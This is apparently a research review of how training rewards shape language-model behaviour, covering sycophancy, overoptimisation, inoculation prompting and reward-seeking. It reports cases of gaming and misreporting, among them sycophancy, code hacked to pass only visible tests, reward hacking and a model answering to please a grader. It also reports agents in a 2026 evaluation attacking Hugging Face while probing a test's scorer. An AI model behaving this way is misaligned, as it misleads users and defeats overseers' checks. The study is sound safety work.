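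The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, which received no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some agreement between the two results was likely, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The test still shows that a gap measured on artificially produced answers predicts the effect on ordinary ones, so measuring the gap is a practical check before training.

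Evidence about training itself is more limited. Shapira and colleagues compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found it was more sycophantic afterwards, but this was only one pair of models, and other features of the training could have contributed.

### How much comes from preference training

If sycophancy came mainly from raters' comparisons, it should rise mostly when developers train on those comparisons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested this on three families of open models with published versions from each stage of training. One of its measures counts agreement that leads to a wrong answer, as judged by the language model GPT-5.4-mini.

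On this measure, sycophancy was already high before any chat training and increased in all three families. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference training, although preference training added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, imitation of example answers added 8.0 points, preference training added 2.2, and a last stage with verifiers added 11.7. Results were similar for agreement with users' opinions and for emotional validation, which preference training increased modestly at most.

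The jump in the verifier stage is hard to explain with raters' preferences. It could come from faulty verifiers or be a side effect of rewarding something else, since verifiers may never score responses to prompts in which a user is mistaken.

Two other results suggest that preferences play a larger role. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B emerged when developers applied the comparison-based method DPO. Training the earlier version to imitate only the preferred answers reproduced less than half of the increase. Six methods that also pushed the model away from the rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO's effect. The model seems to have learned from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, even though the preferred answers were not openly sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 comparisons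 that a detection tool had linked to the behaviour had little effect on it, as one would expect if many comparisons each contributed slightly.

The other result, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), comes from a study of 17 language models. Alignment training amplified sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, so the effect of size probably depends on which models are tested and how sycophancy is measured.

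The covariance result is compatible with all these findings. It describes how optimisation changes a given base model under a given reward, but it doesn't determine how large the reward gap is in practice. The share of agreeing answers at the start, p, already reflects all the effects of earlier stages.

### Whether raters are breaking their instructions

Shapira and colleagues attribute a verifier's bias to its specification and a reward model's bias to the raters' preferences. They see this distinction as a reason to use feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models.

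One reply is that the raters may have ignored their instructions. If a developer asked for truthful answers and a rater chose a false one because it was kinder, her score is an error by the developer's standard, even if she would defend it. The reward model then reflects a failure of quality control as well as a human preference for kinder answers.

The reply affects the remedy but not the mathematics, because B has the same value whether or not raters follow their instructions. Raters who ignore a rule need better training and checking. But if the instructions themselves put helpfulness first, as Ouyang and colleagues' training instructions did, raters who follow them more closely could make the bias worse. A developer could distinguish these cases by having people judge the same mixed pairs again, once with a rule that truth comes first and once with both that rule and the facts. Shapira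 and colleagues worked with existing reward models and collected no new human judgements, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

The reply fails for ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button, because nobody has given them instructions to break. The developer who turns those clicks into rewards decides what they should count for. If users like agreement and the developer wants accuracy, the mistake is in that decision, which looks much more like a specification failure than an error by the users.

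Users also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a person who holds a false belief may write it into a prompt and then reward the answer that confirms it. An independent rater would be less likely to share the belief. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, though it is plausible and easy to test.

### A penalty for agreement

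Since better data may be hard to get, Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. They consider all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. RLHF reaches that policy if the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

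λ = (1/β) × log(w₁ / w₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the example with a gap of half a point, w₁ / w₀ is e^(β × 0.5), so λ is 0.5 at any pressure. Agreeing answers then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and their share stays at 30%. The penalty leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones. The penalty prevents the share of agreeing answers from rising but doesn't reduce the original 30%.

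A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average across prompts.

Either version needs a program that detects agreement. The program must also identify when the user's belief is false, or it will penalise answers that agree with users who are right. Obvious agreement is easy to detect, but an answer can also endorse a belief by mentioning only the facts that support it. Suppose the detector misses half of the agreeing answers in the example. At β = 4, agreement still rises from 30% to 64%, and nearly nine in ten of the agreeing answers are the kind it misses. The penalty would teach the policy to agree more subtly, while detected agreement fell sharply.

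Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that optimising against a noisy detector could exploit its errors. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who read an agreement signal from a model's internal activity and subtracted it from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. So far, only a theorem supports the claim that the new penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

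### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

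According to that account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, each with a weight. In choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave). The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

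Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal or say how it weighted the signals.

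A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a change could reverse the direction of training. Suppose corrections score 0.4 higher than agreeing answers on the primary signal, and agreeing answers score 0.6 higher on thumbs-up clicks. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, corrections score 0.20 higher overall. If it has 50%, agreeing answers score 0.10 higher. At β = 4, a policy that began with 30% agreement would end at 16% with the first set of weights and at 39% with the second, although neither signal had changed.

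If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, this is close to a pure case of aggregate pressure. The users' thumbs-up ratings were sincere and the engineers could defend each change, but nobody chose the combined result.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release.

- Its automatic tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
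- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, so it probably shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

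OpenAI released the update because it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. These accounts are valuable because few developers describe their rewards in such detail. However, they are the company's own reconstruction, written within days, and outsiders cannot check how much each signal contributed.

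### Overoptimisation

A reward can also fail under optimisation when the raters have no bias, because the reward model has learned their preferences imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called it *overoptimisation* and linked it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

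Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold score, with a and b as constants that depend on the proxy:

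best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

#### Why the score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If error and true quality vary equally and follow bell curves, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score should keep rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

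Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

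These experiments leave out the kind of bias that, in Shapira and colleagues' theory, drives sycophancy. The gold model is correct by definition, so an error means a difference between it and the proxy. If the gold model gave higher scores to agreement, its score could keep rising as the policy became more sycophantic. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimisation, and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work.

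#### What later work has added

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

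Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. They prove that the improvement over the base model cannot exceed

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

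K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, the ceiling rises with √K, which matches the early rise Gao and colleagues measured. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

More data raises the ceiling on improvement only slowly. If q is 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases the KL divergence they support from about 7.6 to about 9.9, which raises the ceiling by 14%.

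Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √log M, under both best-of-N selection and simulated training with a KL penalty. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, as expected for errors that weaken preferences without reversing them. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M. They distinguish less well between √log M and log M, which explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy and clean labels. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training new policies, and the labels again came from an AI system, not people.

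## What the trained system learns from the reward

Optimisation makes rewarded behaviour more common on prompts like those used in training. A finished chatbot also receives prompts unlike any in its training, and its behaviour there depends on what it learned from the rewarded outputs. Knowing whether a reward was an intended judgement, an error or part of an aggregate pressure is not enough to determine what the system learned. It can learn the wrong lesson from a reward that everyone would defend, and it may learn little more than one wrong answer from an incorrect answer key, as in the cases of answer thrashing.

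### One reward, several possible lessons

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Each reward was an intended judgement, because the agent had collected the coin. But running right and seeking the coin earned the same rewards, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. Researchers had to move the coin to find out which the agent had learned.

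This happens because an update strengthens whatever helped produce the rewarded output, even if that isn't why the output deserved its reward. A high reward for the leaflet that calls Sydney the capital could strengthen a tendency to agree with users, write warmly or keep answers short. Each of these tendencies would produce the same leaflet, but they would lead to different answers when a user is wrong about a drug dose.

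An update on one prompt also affects others, because the same weights handle all of them. For a small step,

change in log probability of output 2 ≈ step size × (how good output 1 was) × overlap

The overlap, which is the dot product of the two gradients, measures how far the weight changes that favour output 1 also favour output 2. Rewarding output 1 does not change the probability of output 2 if the overlap is zero, but raises it if the overlap is large, even when output 2 responds to a prompt for which no output was rewarded. A rise of 0.1 in log probability multiplies any small probability by about 1.11, so a habit can grow by the same proportion whether it was common or rare in a given context.

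### How creature words spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that spread beyond the cases in which it was rewarded. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

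The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which explains some of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not give the size of the advantage, but strong optimisation can turn even a small one into a habit.

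OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the words became more common under those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The formula for overlap predicts this if the model produces a goblin metaphor in much the same way under either prompt. Another reward that favoured the words everywhere could produce the same pattern, but OpenAI's explanation is more likely because the words were concentrated in Nerdy responses and the Nerdy reward was biased towards them.

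Reusing outputs for training then strengthened the habit. Developers often take a model's outputs as examples for further training by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, some rewarded playful outputs contained creature words, and those words became more common. OpenAI says developers then used outputs containing them as examples, which made the model still more likely to produce them. With invented numbers, if a word starts in 0.1% of outputs and is 1.5 times as common in the examples chosen from each round's outputs, it reaches about 0.8% after five rounds.

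GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched its training examples and found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

| Step | What kind of signal it was |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rewards playful language under the Nerdy instructions | Intended judgement |
| Outputs with creature words tend to score higher than other outputs for the same task | Aggregate pressure, because a single goblin can be charming but nobody chose to favour goblins |
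| The words spread to prompts without the Nerdy instructions | None of the three, because this reward did not apply there |
| Outputs with the words become examples for later training | Aggregate pressure from many examples that each looked acceptable |

The second step is the hardest to classify. If the designers would have scored a goblin metaphor and an equally playful kettle metaphor the same, but the scoring system gave the goblin metaphor more points, the extra points were an error. OpenAI says it gave the high rewards unknowingly, which fits both descriptions. The third step had no score to classify, so inspecting rewards on ordinary prompts would have revealed nothing.

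OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It made the last two changes together, so a later drop in mentions of goblins would not show how much each contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

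OpenAI's case suggests that the prompt, as well as the output, affects what a model learns. A model might learn less of a bad habit if the training prompt openly asks for it. Two groups tested this idea, called *inoculation prompting*, in October 2025. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left it out when they tested the model.

Both groups trained their models by imitation, not with rewards. The two methods are closely related, because imitating an example answer changes the weights in the same direction as giving that answer a reward of 1. The main difference is that, in imitation, the policy usually did not generate the example itself.

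#### Hacked code, biased reviews and wrong sums

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used examples that taught both a useful skill and a fault. In one experiment, they trained the language model Qwen2-7B on Python problems whose example answers were all hacks. One problem was to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with 10 as the test case. The example answer returned 2 for every number.

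To inoculate models, the researchers added an instruction during training, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They then gave the trained models new problems without the instruction and checked the answers with two hidden tests. Training without such an instruction had taught the model to hack. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, even though its training data contained no honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked examples.

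They tested three other faults.

- In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. Llama 3 8B learned to rely on this and did badly on reviews where the link was reversed. Telling it during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy.
- Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's answer was always right, and it began to confirm wrong answers too. Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced this, but the wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond".
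- Qwen2-7B imitated 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit. Four of five inoculation instructions reduced the toxicity of its answers more than the rival method, which changes only the prompt at test time.

Instructions tended to work better if they produced the fault before training. The correlation was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for toxicity, 0.57 for sycophancy, and 0.57 for hacked code with another model, Mixtral. This pattern did not hold for Qwen2-7B on code, because that model had not yet learned to follow instructions and no instruction made it hack before training.

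#### Spanish, capital letters and malice

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then showed both habits on unrelated prompts. When they began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish in the tests but still often used capitals.

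They also trained it on a mix of answers, half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues' more serious test concerned *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered. A model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may start to give hostile or dangerous answers about unrelated subjects. Tan's team reproduced this by training models on insecure code, reward hacking and, more surprisingly, answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the hostile answers in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, so the prompt had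 limited how far the effects of training extended to other subjects.

#### Why a request changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model must choose between Spanish and English, and writes Spanish 5% of the time under a neutral prompt but 95% of the time when told to. Training it to imitate a Spanish answer pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to the probability it gave to English. The push is therefore 19 times smaller with the instruction (0.05) than without it (0.95). Wichers and colleagues give much the same explanation.

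Two further tests by Tan and colleagues support it. In the first, a placebo prompt worded much like a working one, but with no mention of the fault, did not prevent emergent misalignment. In the second, they taught a model to associate "You are Alice" with capitals and "You are Bob" with Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

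If a prompt asks for a hack and every answer the policy writes is a hack, the answers all earn about the same reward. Since none earns much more than the average, the rewards don't push the policy to hack more often.

These results show that a model can learn different things from the same approved answer, depending on the context. Code that passes only the visible test is rewarded by mistake if the developer wanted a working program. But if the prompt asks for exactly that code, the reward is an intended judgement and reinforces obedience. This was also the original theory behind the method, but a member of one of the projects rejected it in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. That researcher thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the examples, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

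The experiment with unpopular tastes supports the second view. The prompt asked for an evil assistant, not for recorder solos, so the model was not obeying it when it gave those answers. The prompt may have helped because it already explained whatever sinister quality the model associated with them. If so, the Nerdy instructions would have given little protection against goblins, since they asked for playfulness and never mentioned creatures.

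### Behaviour that stays tied to the training prompt

An inoculated model that behaves well on ordinary prompts may still have learned to show the unwanted behaviour in certain contexts. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to show the behaviour on request. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model it writes insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment, although they had never used that prompt in training.

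In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The model gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave such answers under the same prompts.

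In another experiment, 90 of the training answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt used the same unusual format as those answers. Training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. When the researchers put that instruction back into the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it did so, which suggests that results depend heavily on wording.

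These models imitated answers written by people or other models, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers. To get closer to that case, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then trained it on those answers. With the exact training prompt, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% when it had learned from another model's lies. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had an effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

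Ordinary good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which made it resemble the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%. A model trained on some bad rewards among many good ones could therefore pass a developer's tests and still misbehave in settings that resemble the bad cases.

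#### How much of the effect is inoculation

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, question how much of the original effect comes from the meaning of the added prompt. Any fixed text that is present in training but absent in testing makes the two situations less alike, and everything a model learned may come to depend on that text. The unwanted behaviour would then disappear in testing even if the prompt were unrelated to it.

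Researchers repeated or extended seven experiments from the two 2025 papers. In several, an irrelevant sentence also suppressed the unwanted behaviour, at least partly. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the useful behaviour as well. Rewording the prompt thousands of ways, so that no fixed text appeared throughout the data, usually restored the useful behaviour but often restored the unwanted behaviour too.

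This conflicts with the 2025 papers, in which unrelated instructions did little. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Riché and Warncke think inoculation is mostly genuine where it works well. They could not measure how much of each result came from the mismatch, and they mainly used smaller models, with one training run per result. In their version of the Spanish experiment, irrelevant sentences suppressed neither habit. Their results do not show that inoculation is an illusion, but they are a good reason to include irrelevant and reworded prompts in any test of it.

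The method's value for training with rewards is also in dispute. Mallen, who worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that imitation needed instructions specific to the fault, while Anthropic found that general ones worked well in reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that the general prompt led the policy to write its own hacks, so the prompt already accounts for them. Kohonen argues that inoculation is suited to limiting how a lesson generalises and should not be used against reward hacking itself. Asking a policy to hack is also risky, because it may spend its training practising hacks instead of solving the task.

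### Whether a system comes to pursue reward

From thousands of rewards, a policy might also learn the more general strategy of finding out what earns a high score and doing that. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such a policy.

#### The case against assuming it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people should not expect a trained system to become a *reward optimizer* merely because the training algorithm increases reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer that had been rewarded for eating pizza would pass up the pizza to get the reward alone.

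Turner describes reward as shaping the policy's internal processes during training by strengthening those that led to the rewarded action. If those processes served to find pizza, the policy gets better at finding pizza, but the update does not require it to represent the reward or have it as a goal. The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewarded outputs, including the common algorithms for language models.

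The coin and goblin examples both fit this account. The agent that ran right was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward, and GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in conversations where doing so could not earn any reward.

One part of Turner's original argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before they receive any reward. Turner had argued that training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward in a policy that has never had them, and expected early training to fix other goals first. Turner has since accepted the objection and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

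#### The case that training can select for it

The opposing argument is that when graders make mistakes, training favours a policy that always gives the output it expects the grader to favour over one that always does what the user wants. Suppose the grader favours the wrong output on 5% of tasks. The policy that does what the user wants loses reward on those tasks, while the other loses none if it predicts the grader correctly. A single habit that works on all tasks also becomes more useful as the tasks become more varied.

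*Demand characteristics* compares this to a problem in psychology, where people who guess an experiment's purpose change their behaviour to fit it. As models learn more about how developers train them, they may likewise respond to what developers seem to be measuring.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study cases in which a model thinks about feedback or oversight that its task does not mention. In one transcript that OpenAI published, a model deciding how to answer a company's board wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". But transcripts are a poor measure of how much grades affect a model's behaviour, because a model can mention grades without acting on them, or be influenced by them without saying so.

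#### Measuring it by changing what a model believes

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind the article by Højmark and colleagues, starts from the problem that, whenever the grader rewards doing the task, a model disposed to please the grader behaves identically to one disposed to do the task. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

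1. They wrote fictional articles, news reports and textbooks stating that graders reward one style of Python code while users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The result is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate in the first copy − rate in the second copy

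If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that uses the style out of habit has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user has a negative gap. The swap matters because a model told only what the grader wants might infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues measured several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, including in a test where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise.

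To check the measure, they applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned hacking less thoroughly.

This is the best direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to a grader. In one case, a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text implying that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. That is close to Turner's choice of reward without the task. However, the increase appeared in unreleased versions from one company's training run. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning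 About Reward*, one researcher argued that safety training does not completely undo the tendency, but left open how much of it the training removes and how much it only masks.

#### Reflexes and pursuit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay from 2026, narrows the dispute by distinguishing reflexes from the pursuit of reward. A *reflex* is a habit that earned rewards in training and continues even where it is useless. A model that *pursues* reward adapts its behaviour to whatever the grader seems to reward. The essay classes many everyday faults of current models as reflexes. For example, a model can agree that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and still go on making them. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to fool her, would stop.

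A co-author of the reward-seeking study replied that the evidence for adaptation keeps growing across models, and that models often hack rewards in ordinary coding work. The essay's writer agreed that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but maintained that this depends on the setting and explains little of how models behave in most people's everyday use. To explain why the setting matters, another participant suggested that when a task looks realistic and the grading is complex, guessing the grader's wishes is hard, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

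The most dramatic evidence that AI systems attend to a score comes from an evaluation rather than from training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), OpenAI first reported that the agents attacked it to steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also put great effort into satisfying a check they wrongly believed the scorer would make.

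Fixed reflexes can't easily explain elaborate plans based on a false belief about a scorer. The agents were adapting to what they expected would pass, as the reward-seeking account predicts. But many of them had tasks they couldn't complete as intended, so those agents never faced Turner's choice between the task and the reward. An agent that was strongly driven to finish its task, and that equated finishing with a passing score, might have done the same.

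METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not examine the agents' training. Before publishing these findings, METR had urged AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, The Decoder reported.
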